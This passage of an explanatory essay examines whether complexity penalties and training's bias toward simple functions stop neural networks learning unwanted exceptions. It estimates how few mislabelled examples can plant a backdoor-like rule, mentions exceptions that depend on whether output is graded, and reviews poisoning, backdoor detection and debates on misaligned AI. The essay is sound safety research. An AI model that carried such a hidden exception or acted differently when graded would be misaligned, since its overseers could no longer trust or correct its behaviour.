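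Trainers can fill gaps of this kind with more examples if they know where the gaps are. The essay describes how Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, tried to train a classifier to recognise every injury in a piece of fiction. Redwood paid people to find passages that fooled the classifier, and trained it on about 6,000 of them. Finding another such passage then took 26 minutes on average, compared with 13 before. Some errors came from poor comprehension rather than a narrow concept of injury. In one passage, the classifier missed that a timer running out meant a crate would crush someone's legs.

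### Exceptions the trainers want

The intended rule usually has exceptions too. A system that follows "don't harm humans" should still allow a surgeon to cut open a patient who has consented. Redwood's raters ended up with an eight-page definition of violence that included injuries to vampires but not to zombies.

A complexity penalty applies to wanted and unwanted exceptions alike. With a weight of λ on the length of the rule and 1% label noise, training adopts an exception only if

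6.63 × (supporting examples) > λ × (bits for the exception).

The number of supporting examples is the number the rule gets right only with the exception, minus the number it gets right only without it. The table applies this condition to four exceptions, using an invented figure of 30 bits for each surgical exception.

| Exception | Bits | Supporting examples | Adopted if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
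| Surgery with consent | 30 | 1,000 | 221 |
| Emergency surgery on an unconscious patient | 30 | 3 | 0.66 |
| One date, with four wrong labels | 25.2 | 4 | 1.05 |
| One date, with no examples | 25.2 | 0 | never, for positive λ |

The trainers want the first two exceptions and not the others, but no value of λ achieves this. Any λ low enough to keep the emergency surgery exception also keeps the date exception supported by four wrong labels. A λ of 10 excludes that date exception and keeps the exception for surgery with consent, but it also excludes the one for emergency surgery. A λ above 221 excludes both surgical exceptions.

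Any positive λ is enough to reject the date exception with no examples, so a stronger penalty gives no further protection against it. A stronger penalty helps only against exceptions supported by some data, and it also makes the model less likely to learn rare exceptions that the trainers want.

Neural networks can show the same effect. The experiments in *To grok or not to grok* (2023) used simple algorithmic tasks in which some of the training labels were deliberately wrong. Without a penalty, large enough networks memorised the wrong labels and were still almost perfect on new examples. With weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, the networks stopped fitting the wrong labels and gave the correct answers. Trainers want this when the odd examples are mistakes, but nothing in the loss distinguishes a mistake from a correctly labelled exception, such as a case of emergency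 surgery.

*Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) works out how λ affects the error rate on new examples from the training source. The results are for the worst combination of description language and data source. Suppose the best short rule is wrong on 1% of examples. By the paper's formula, the rule that MDL selects with λ = 1 can be wrong on about 5.4%, even with unlimited data, because the penalty is too weak to keep out exceptions that fit the noise. As λ approaches zero, the error can approach 100%. If λ is more than ten times the number of examples, the penalty overwhelms the data and the error can approach 50%. If λ grows in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, the error eventually falls to that of the best short rule.

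With this square-root choice, the system learns rare exceptions much later. Suppose that one example in a million is a case of emergency surgery. With λ = 1, training adopts the 30-bit exception after about five million examples, which include about five surgery cases. With λ equal to the square root of the number of examples, it takes about 20 trillion examples. Zhu and Srebro's result concerns the average error, which hardly changes if the system is wrong about one case in a million, although those errors matter a good deal to the patients concerned.

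### Which exceptions are short

An exception takes few bits if the system already tracks its condition for some other purpose, because the rule can refer to the condition without defining it. Referring to one of 1,000 tracked conditions takes about 10 bits, and referring to one of a million takes only about 20. Yang, Li and colleagues similarly calculate that making a whole class of rules a million times larger adds only about 20 to the complexity term in the usual guarantee. They consider this an advantage of general-purpose models, since the extra rules do little harm to accuracy on familiar inputs. But a system that tracks more conditions can also describe many more exceptions in few bits.

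A language model probably has to track the date, the conversation's language and topic, and the user's apparent age to predict text well. Exceptions that depend on any of these should therefore be short, and so should exceptions that depend on whether someone is grading the output, if the model tracks that. An exception for people whose house number leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 13 would probably be longer, because it would have to specify the calculation.

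The clause can also take fewer than 10 bits. If the intended rule already makes an exception for surgery, an unwanted exception can be added to that one with an "or". If that takes 3 bits instead of 10, the purple-hair exception falls from 19 bits to 12, and two wrong labels are enough to outweigh it.

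## Complexity penalties that can be added to the training of a neural network

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so designers have to penalise something they can calculate from the weights. The penalty also has to change smoothly as the weights change, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves each weight a little in whichever direction lowers the objective. The common penalties are smooth, or nearly so, but they measure something other than description length.

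### Size and number of weights

The L2 penalty, or weight decay, is

λ Σ w²,

where the sum runs over all the weights w. It charges for size, and it charges large weights disproportionately: one weight of 1 costs ten times as much as ten weights of 0.1.

L2 matches a description length, but under a crude code. Suppose Alice rounds every weight to the same fine grid and encodes the results with a code designed for a normal distribution centred on zero. Each weight w then takes a constant number of bits plus an amount proportional to w². L2 leaves out the constant because it is the same for every weight, including zero, but on a fine grid the constant makes up most of the message.

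The L1 penalty is λ Σ |w|. Its slope stays constant as a weight approaches zero, whereas the slope of the L2 penalty shrinks, so L1 tends to push unhelpful weights all the way to zero. Both penalties depend on the size of a weight and not on its number of digits, so both are smaller for 0.02234 than for 0.1. Abudy and colleagues warn that a network could in principle store its entire training text in the digits of a single weight.

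The L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for every non-zero weight, whatever its value. A weight whose digits encode a whole text would therefore receive the same penalty as a weight of 1. The penalty also ignores the information needed to specify which weights are non-zero. If a million of a network's billion weights are non-zero, listing their positions takes about 11 million bits.

The number of nonzero weights changes in whole steps, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limit that number directly instead. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lower the limit until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

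### One function with many norms

A ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the input by a positive number c therefore multiplies the output by c. If we multiply all the weights and biases going into a layer of ReLU units by c, and divide all the weights coming out of it by c, the two changes cancel and the network gives the same output as before on every input.

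The norm does change. If the squares of the incoming weights add up to 9 and those of the outgoing weights to 1, the total after rescaling is

9c² + 1/c².

The squared L2 norm of the weights is 10 at c = 1 and about 900 at c = 10, with a minimum of 6 at c² = 1/3. Changing the scaling factor c doesn't change the network's rule, so a large norm is not evidence that the rule is complicated. Training with an L2 penalty partly corrects for this, because it moves the weights towards the scaling with the smallest norm.

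But even when the weights are scaled to minimise the penalty, L2 can penalise an exception very little. Suppose the network already has a feature for purple hair, with activation a when purple hair is present. An exception needs a path from that feature to the output. Let weight u connect the feature to a ReLU unit, and weight v connect that unit to the output. To shift the output by 1, the path needs u × v × a = 1. Since u² + v² is at least 2uv, the squared norm of the path is at least 2/a, and it equals 2/a when both weights are 1/√a. The table gives the minimum penalty for this path with λ set to 1.

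| Activation a | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 6.3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |

A code that refers to features by number would use the same number of bits for the exception in each row, but the L2 penalty for the exception is a thousand times smaller in the last row than in the first.

This affects how much misleading data is needed to plant an exception. With 1% label noise, a contrary example reduces the loss by 6.63 bits if the network changes its prediction from 1% to 99%. That change requires a shift of 9.2 in the log-odds (the quantity that such a network usually outputs), so the penalty on the path is 18.4 at a = 1 and 0.18 at a = 100. If we measure the loss in bits and set λ to 1, it takes three contrary examples to outweigh the penalty for the full exception on the weaker feature, while one is more than enough on the stronger feature.

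An exception that no training example supports still disappears under weight decay, whatever the activation function. If each step multiplies the two weights on the exception's path by 0.99999, the path's effect halves about every 35,000 steps. But if those weights also reduce the loss on ordinary inputs, training will keep them in place.

### Bits per weight and rank

A penalty on precision charges for the digits directly. If every weight has to take one of sixteen values, each weight needs 4 bits, and nobody can hide a text in one of them. Designers can also let the number of bits vary and penalise the total,

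λ Σ bits(w).

This is much closer to description length than a norm is. It can still overestimate a rule's complexity, because a short rule may occupy many weights, and writing them out one by one misses any pattern among them.

Rank penalties apply to whole matrices. They are most familiar from fine-tuning, where trainers adjust a network that they or others have already trained. Instead of changing all the entries of an m × n weight matrix W, they use

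W + UVᵀ,

where U has r columns of length m and V has r columns of length n. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, r = 8 reduces the number of adjustable entries from 16.8 million to 65,536. The rank r limits how many independent directions the update can act in.

Unfortunately, a rank-one update is enough to create a simple exception. Such an update adds a fixed vector u to the layer's output, in proportion to how far the input points along another vector v. If v is the direction in which the network represents purple hair, the update can produce the hair exception. No change to the matrix can have a lower rank, so this exception incurs the smallest possible rank penalty.

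### Training that starts from the right answer

Abudy and colleagues compared L1, L2 and a precision penalty on tasks where they knew the intended rule exactly. In each task, a network had to predict every next symbol in strings from a small formal language. Each string in aⁿbⁿ is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, and aⁿbⁿcⁿ adds the same number of c's. Dyck-1 consists of balanced brackets of one kind, and Dyck-2 uses two kinds. The other two languages were nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)) and a small fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep".

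For each language the researchers had a "golden" network, one that gives exactly the right probability to every next symbol. They took some of these from earlier work and built others by hand. They then included the golden network at the start of the search and checked whether it was kept under the objective. This test separates a bad objective from a bad search, because the search starts with the correct solution and doesn't have to find it.

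The code in their MDL objective described the network's units, activation functions, connections and weights, with the weights written as fractions. This objective isn't differentiable, so they used a genetic algorithm, which changes networks at random and keeps the ones that score better. They ran it with 500 populations of 500 networks each, for up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours.

In the first experiment, the algorithm could change both the weights and the structure. The table shows each selected network's code length in bits, followed in brackets by how far its test loss was above the theoretical optimum.

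| Language | Golden network | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) | 736 (0.6%) |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
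| Toy English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

On aⁿbⁿ, the L2 penalty cut the sum of squared weights from 15.00 to 2.92, but the code length rose from 139 bits to 600 and the network was no longer correct. On Dyck-2, runs with either norm penalty ended up further from the optimum than runs without a penalty, though in the runs without a penalty code length was capped at roughly three times the golden network's.

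MDL came closest to the optimum on every language, but on two of them it selected a shorter rule over the perfect one. On Dyck-2, the selected network was 252 bits shorter than the golden one, and its training loss was only 9 bits higher. On toy English, the selected network was 456 bits shorter than the golden one and fitted the training data slightly better, but it assigned zero probability to at least one correct next symbol in the test set. This network used a shortcut rule, yet it scored better on the MDL objective than a perfect solution that was available from the start.

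The percentages also understate failures on long strings, because the test weights each string by how often the language produces it. For aⁿbⁿ, strings with more than 24 a's make up about 0.02% of the total. The researchers replaced zero probabilities with 10⁻¹⁰, so each time a network gives a correct symbol zero probability, its loss rises by about 33 bits. A network that made this error once on every string with more than 24 a's would still score only about 0.2% above the optimum. The network trained with L1 on aⁿbⁿ has this score, and it gave a correct symbol zero probability before the researchers replaced the zeros.

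A second experiment fixed the structure and let the genetic algorithm change only weights and biases. MDL stayed within 0.8% of the optimum on all six languages, while L2 reached 39.3% above it on toy English. The differences on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ almost vanished. The third experiment used gradient descent, which ruled out MDL, on the three languages whose golden networks allowed it. L2 ended 0.3% to 4.4% above the optimum and L1 0.5% to 5.0%, against 0.1% to 1.0% with no penalty. These runs used only λ = 1, so a weaker norm penalty might have ended closer to the optimum.

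Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had already found the same pattern for one formal language. The correct solution was an optimum under MDL but not under L1 or L2. All of these experiments used tiny networks, with golden versions that take less than 1,000 bits to describe. They show which solutions score best under each objective when a correct one is available, but nobody has a golden network for a goal like "don't harm humans".

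### Bits-back coding

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed a smooth measure of precision in 1993, based on the observation that most weights don't have to be exact. For each weight she sends Bob, Alice chooses a bell curve with mean μ and spread s, and draws the weight at random from it. She uses the bits of another message that Bob wants to make the random draws. Once Bob has all the labels, he can repeat the training, recover the curves and work out which bits she used. Those bits are subtracted from the length of the message that describes the weights, which is why the method is called "bits-back".

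If Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a bell curve with mean zero and spread σ, the net cost of a weight in bits is

log₂(σ/s) + (μ² + s² − σ²) / (2σ² ln 2).

If σ = 1, a weight with μ = 1 and s = 0.001 takes about 10 bits to encode. Reducing μ to 0.01 shortens the code by only 0.7 bits, while making the weight ten times less precise (s = 0.01) shortens it by 3.3 bits. If s is fixed at the same value for all weights, only the μ² term of the bits-back code length varies. That term is the L2 penalty, so L2 does not penalise precision.

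With bits-back coding, the penalty is no longer lower for strong features. When a = 100, an error in either weight of the two-weight path changes the output more than when a = 1. To keep the output equally accurate, the two weights together need 6.6 more bits of precision, but their smaller size saves only 1.4 bits.

The penalty also works against exceptions that never come up in training. During training, the network runs with random noise on its weights. If no example involves purple hair, noise on a weight that serves only the purple-hair exception doesn't raise the loss. The penalty for that weight is lowest when its distribution matches the agreed bell curve, which has a mean of zero and incurs no penalty.

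Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, 2025) built a complexity penalty for Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each group of weights is encoded using a shared mixture of several bell curves, so weights that cluster around a few values take fewer bits. They prove that, as the Transformer's size limits increase, the shortest code length for any data set comes within a constant of that of the best two-part code. As with the invariance theorem, the constant may be large.

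The penalty was tested on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The test strings had lengths that the training data did not cover, so the test directly measured out-of-distribution behaviour.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss only | not counted | 100% | 56.4% |
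| Random | Loss plus bits-back | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Loss plus bits-back | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would get about 50%. The penalised objective strongly favours the correct network, whose weights take 870 bits to encode instead of 2.8 million. Making the penalty smooth allowed gradient descent to run on it, but training from random weights never came near the correct network. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the problem to the shared bell curves, which merged into one, so clustering the weights no longer saved any bits.

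### Small circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how networks compute their outputs, have developed a different way to simplify them. They look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their sparse Transformers on Python code and then measured circuits for 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as many units as possible by freezing them at their average activation, while keeping the task loss at a target level. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with a similar training loss.

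One task was to decide whether a list in Python code should end with one closing bracket or two. The circuit had seven nodes and four connections. It detected opening brackets, averaged the detections over all the text so far and compared the average with a threshold. The intended rule is to count the brackets that are still open. Averaging gives the same answer as counting on short lists, but the average falls in a long list because opening brackets are a smaller share of the text.

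The researchers predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. This is the clearest out-of-distribution test among the sparse-circuit papers of 2025 and 2026, and it showed that a very sparse network had learned a shortcut rule. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which fits the tendency of training to find simple functions even without a complexity penalty. The test shows that sparsity can make a shortcut readable enough for people to predict where it will fail, but not whether sparsity makes such failures more or less common.

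Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as a challenge. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), an automated method found readable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the non-zero weights with a large effect on the loss, compared with 0–3% in dense models. The descriptions were checked on text that was not used to find them, but this check does not show how the models behave in unfamiliar situations.

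To penalise the size of the circuit itself, designers would first have to define the circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained Transformers with up to 90% of their weights at zero to predict the next step in short formal proofs. They argue that several different circuits can preserve the same behaviour. Circuits from a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero seemed to share most of their attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the text) when a fixed rule broke ties between equally ranked heads. The overlap fell sharply with random tie-breaking.

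A penalty on circuit size would also miss some exceptions that a limit on all weights covers. The smallest circuit for a task contains only the parts needed to handle the task's examples. If none of those examples involves purple hair, the weights that produce the hair exception lie outside the circuit, so the penalty doesn't apply to them.

### Decomposing weights into mechanisms

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply MDL to the explanation of a network that has already finished training. They write its weights as a sum of components, each as large as the full set of weights but mostly much simpler. One loss makes the components add up to the original weights. A second makes the few most relevant components reproduce the network's output on each input. The third keeps the components simple by penalising

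Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_c,l),

where P_c,l is the part of component c in layer l, and s_c(x) is 1 if the component is active on input x and 0 if it isn't. Rank isn't smooth either, so in practice they penalise a sum of powers of each matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each direction.

The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation it needed by using only rank-one pieces and removing random amounts of the supposedly unused ones to check that the output stayed the same. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, replaced the random removals with the most damaging ones they could find. They decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters and used the result to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

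These papers measure how well the components account for a trained network, and their main experiments don't test whether simpler mechanisms lead to better behaviour out of distribution. They couldn't easily test this, because decomposition doesn't change the network's rule. A designer could in principle add the same losses to the original training, so that the network and its explanation became simpler together. However, the simplicity loss penalises only components that are active on the data. A mechanism for purple hair that is never active on that data adds nothing to the loss, and in the 2026 method it could end up in the remainder, an extra term that holds whatever part of the original weights the components don't account for.

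## The preference for simple functions that training already has

Neural networks tend to learn fairly simple functions even without a complexity penalty. The usual explanation is that far more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one. Training starts from random weights, so it is more likely to end at a function that many settings produce.

### Counting weight settings

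A single unit is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Two such inputs allow 16 possible functions, which share the settings very unevenly:

| Function | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
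| Each of eleven others, such as "both inputs are 1" | 1 |
| Each of the last three, such as "exactly one input is 1" | 0 |

Someone who picks the setting at random gets a constant function 59% of the time, although only two of the 16 functions are constant.

In a real network the weights vary continuously, so we measure volume instead of counting settings. A function's volume is the probability that random starting weights produce it. Suppose a network makes an exception for purple hair only if each of ten particular weights lies in the upper half of its range, and otherwise follows the intended rule. The function with the exception then has a volume of 1/1,024. Each halving of the volume adds one bit to the description length, so volume works as a prior, and the description language is the architecture together with the distribution of its starting weights.

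### Random networks

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis published the best-known early evidence in 2018. They gave networks random weights and looked at which functions came up. The probability of a function f fell off exponentially with its complexity, roughly within the bound

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. K(f) stands in for Kolmogorov complexity and measures how well a Lempel-Ziv method, a relative of the one behind zip files, compresses the list of the function's outputs. But nobody could change the strength of the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalised.

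In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found that the bias towards simple functions in networks built from tanh units weakens as the spread of the starting weights grows. Tanh units squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. The researchers compared networks with a spread of 1 and a spread of 8. The networks had ten layers of 40 units and learned functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each string of seven bits. There are 128 such strings and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions.

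The researchers trained each network on 64 of the strings until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than guessing on the test strings, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. Networks with the strong bias made significantly fewer test errors than those with the weak bias when the target function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex.

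The weaker bias was still large. Networks with a spread of 8 produced the simplest functions an estimated 10²⁵ times more often than the average function. But this was too little to offset the number of complex functions, since the number with a complexity of K bits grows as 2^K. If each has a probability of 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely overall. Networks with a spread of 1 came close to this. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions with a complexity of 110 bits would together be 1,024 times as likely as those with a complexity of 10 bits. The preprint version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), proves that at the extreme, every function is equally likely.

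The strong bias also had a drawback, because the function that networks with it learned most often was usually simpler than the target. This shortcut rule fitted all 64 training strings but differed from the target on some of the other strings. Networks with the weak bias usually learned functions more complex than the target.

Mingard and colleagues also tried an explicit limit, discarding every learned function above a chosen complexity. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the networks usually couldn't fit the training data. A limit above the target's complexity made little difference to the strongly biased networks, which rarely learned functions that complex. An explicit penalty may therefore add little to the accuracy of a network that already has a strong bias, at least on inputs like those in the training data.

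Experiments with photographs and handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. A wider spread of starting weights led to more test errors, and the difference between strongly and weakly biased networks shrank when 25% or 50% of the digits were deliberately mislabelled. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence for the same mechanism is less direct.

### Trained networks

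Random networks are informative only if training finds functions in roughly the same proportions, and gradient descent could have its own bias. Mingard and colleagues tested this in their 2020 paper. In a typical experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, each from new random weights, until it made no training errors. They identified each network's function by its answers on a set of test inputs and counted how often each function came up.

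They then estimated how often each function would appear if someone drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data. These frequencies closely matched those from actual training across several architectures and variants of gradient descent, on data that included handwritten digits and film reviews. The estimated probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found the same few simple, accurate functions as random drawing would. Changing the optimiser or the number of examples per step made less difference.

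Training therefore roughly resembles the learner from the date example that draws one rule at random by prior weight and keeps it. Such a learner is unlikely to pick up any particular exception, but there are many possible exceptions and their probabilities add up. A penalty could reduce the risk of learning an exception if it led training to the shortest rule instead of a randomly drawn one. The 2020 experiments don't show how large the risk is in practice, because the test inputs came from the same collections as the training data.

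### Local volume

Nobody can measure a function's total volume in a large network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the region around one trained network in which the outputs stay nearly the same:

1. Pick a random direction and move all the weights along it until the outputs on some sample inputs have changed by a set amount, usually an average of 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits).
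2. Record the distance, and repeat for other directions.
3. Combine the distances into a volume, giving more weight to places where random starting weights are more likely to fall.

A plain average over random directions almost always underestimates the region's volume by millions of orders of magnitude. This is because most of the volume lies along a few directions in which the region stretches very far, and random directions usually miss them. The method therefore samples the flatter directions more often and corrects for this. The resulting estimates are larger, but Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close they are to the true volume.

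The bits-back argument turns this volume into a description length. A region that random starting weights land in with probability 2^−L takes about L bits to specify.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits computers often use to store a weight. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to absolute description length, though it could still be useful for comparing networks.

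Scherlis and Belrose compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by adding a term to its loss that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. Both had a low training loss, but the poisoned network did worse on new images. It also ended with a smaller local volume and so a longer description. For roughly the first 30,000 training steps, however, its volume was larger than the normal network's, apparently because the extra term slowed its learning. A large volume can therefore also mean that a network has not learned much yet.

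The difference in volume appeared even when the researchers measured it on only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. This is encouraging for safety, and Scherlis and Belrose hope such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors and other hidden behaviour. But poisoning had made the network worse on ordinary new images, whereas the purple-hair exception has no effect on ordinary inputs. Weights that serve only that exception don't reduce the measured volume unless the sample includes purple hair.

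### Singular learning theory

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which describes how the balance between accuracy and simplicity changes as data accumulate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply it to AI alignment. For a learner that follows Bayes's theorem, they give the cost of a solution after n examples as approximately

n × loss + λ × ln n.

The solution with the lower score is more probable. The loss here is the average per example, in nats. λ now stands for the local learning coefficient, which measures a solution's effective dimension, rather than the strength of a penalty as before.

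The second term comes from the volume of weight settings near a solution that have a loss within c of the minimum. This volume shrinks in proportion to c^λ as c gets smaller. Halving c halves the volume if λ is 1, but leaves only 1/64 of it if λ is 6. With n examples, the tolerable excess loss is roughly 1/n, so the remaining volume is proportional to n^−λ, whose negative logarithm is λ ln n. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. It can be much lower in a neural network, because many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged.

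Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one, but a λ that is lower by 5. The simple solution has the lower cost as long as 0.01n is less than 5 ln n:

| Examples n | Cost of the extra loss, 0.01n | Saving from simplicity, 5 ln n | Lower total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | Simple solution |
| 4,168 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | Accurate solution |

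The simple solution is favoured until about 4,200 examples. In Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' illustration, that solution is misaligned, even though the trainers have specified their aims perfectly. With enough data the trainers would get what they asked for, but with less they may get a simplified version. The researchers add that pruning and quantisation, which shrink a finished network so that it can run on a phone or a robot, can make the problem worse because these methods also trade accuracy for simplicity.

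If a shortcut rule makes no errors on the training distribution, the first term is the same for both solutions, and the simpler shortcut remains more probable however large n becomes. If its λ is lower by 5, its relative probability grows as n⁵, so more data of the same kind makes the shortcut more likely.

The same calculation doesn't necessarily count against the purple-hair exception, because λ depends on the data as well as on the network. If the weights behind the exception don't change the network's output on any input that the data source produces, they don't affect the loss, so they don't raise λ. The probability of the exception relative to the intended rule is then the ratio of their volumes, whatever the value of n.

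These results describe Bayesian learners, and gradient descent doesn't always find the weights with the highest posterior probability. An experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) suggests that the trade-off can still appear during ordinary training. They trained Transformers on linear regression problems. The networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then settled on one that memorised the training problems and had a higher estimated λ.

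### Measuring the bias of a training run

A designer considering a penalty may want to know how strong a penalty training already has the effect of applying. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimate this from the slope of the loss at the final weights. If training has stopped where the loss still slopes, they assume that an unseen penalty with the opposite slope is holding the weights there. For example, suppose a weight has ended at 2, where the slope of the loss is −0.4. An L2 penalty of λw² has slope 2λw, which is 4λ at this point, so it balances the loss if λ = 0.1. With many weights, the method finds the λ that comes closest to balancing all the slopes at once.

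Rudoler and colleagues first recovered penalties they had added themselves. They then studied early stopping, which ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. On a linear regression problem with ten coefficients, they replaced early stopping with the estimated penalty and got the same coefficients. They also studied dropout, which switches off random units during training. In networks that classified handwritten digits, more dropout corresponded to a stronger L2 penalty for every network size they tried, and the effect was largest in narrow networks.

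The method can fit only the kinds of penalty that the researchers propose, and it distinguishes poorly between penalties with similar slopes, such as L1 and L2 on very small weights. For dropout, Rudoler and colleagues fitted only an L2 penalty, which gives little information about description length.

Prequential regret is closer to description length. It is the number of extra bits that prequential coding needs compared with coding the same data using the final network. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested image classifiers, including 540 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Across those 540, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss, while an estimate of how much information the weights retain about the training set had a correlation of only 0.25.

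Three of the 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, had a negative regret, although a description length can't be negative. All three were small, had very strong weight decay, and classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly.

Neither this paper nor the one by Rudoler and colleagues tests behaviour on unfamiliar inputs in its main experiments.

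### The dispute over counting arguments

The bias towards simple functions matters to a long-running debate about whether advanced AI would be dangerous by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that trainers won't get the goals they train for. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares suggest that a powerful AI's preferences might differ each time it was trained. Writers on his side often argue that a great many possible AIs would behave well in training and that most of them are nothing like what the programmers intended, so the programmers will probably get an unintended one.

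Zack Davis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, objects that this argument leaves out how strongly training favours some functions over others. Deep learning works because simple functions take up far more of weight space than complicated ones, so the number of complicated functions that also fit the data proves little. On Davis's view, anyone who argues from the number of functions that fit must explain why the simple ones would be misaligned. Davis finds the prospect of superintelligence terrifying and doesn't claim that it would be safe.

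The experiments with seven-bit strings support Davis on this point. Almost all of the 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training strings do no better than guessing on the other strings, but networks with a strong bias towards simple functions learned simple targets well. If counting the functions that fit the training data were enough to predict what networks learn, ordinary image classifiers would fail on held-out photographs.

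Davis also doubts that the results of training are as chaotic as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Researchers have found paths of low loss connecting the results of separate training runs. Models trained on different data often develop internal representations so similar that one model can use another's without further training. Language models also become useful assistants after training on human or AI feedback, which would be hard to explain if the outcome were close to random.

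Yudkowsky's defenders accept that the bias exists but say it doesn't solve the problem, because several simple functions may fit the same data and nobody knows how to choose data for which the simplest one is safe. A rule that looks bizarre to people may also be simple in a way they don't notice. Image classifiers, for instance, rely on faint patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. Davis regards this as a separate problem, in which the data favour something the trainers overlooked. He agrees that it gets worse when AI systems generate training data faster than people can inspect it.

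A count that weights each rule by its volume avoids Davis's objection, and Davis accepts that a more sophisticated counting argument could succeed. For exception rules, the result of such a count depends on whether there are enough possible exceptions to make up for how improbable each one is, and nobody has measured this for a large model.

Whether the bias helps also depends on what has to be simple. *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, a forum post, imagines asking a future voice assistant for a story. The assistant could copy one from the internet or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. The post predicts that a neural network would copy, because the instructions for copying are shorter, but concedes that this is hard to make precise. A commenter notes that building a new agent to do a task is sometimes simple even if explaining what that agent would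 do is complicated, so a short rule can lead to a complicated and harmful plan.

Davis and Yudkowsky disagree less than the dispute over counting suggests. On Davis's reading, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster includes the claim that the simplest function is itself misaligned, and Davis agrees that this is the claim that needs an argument. A complexity penalty strengthens the preference for simple functions that training already has, so whether it would help depends on whether this claim is true.

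## Experiments on rules with exceptions

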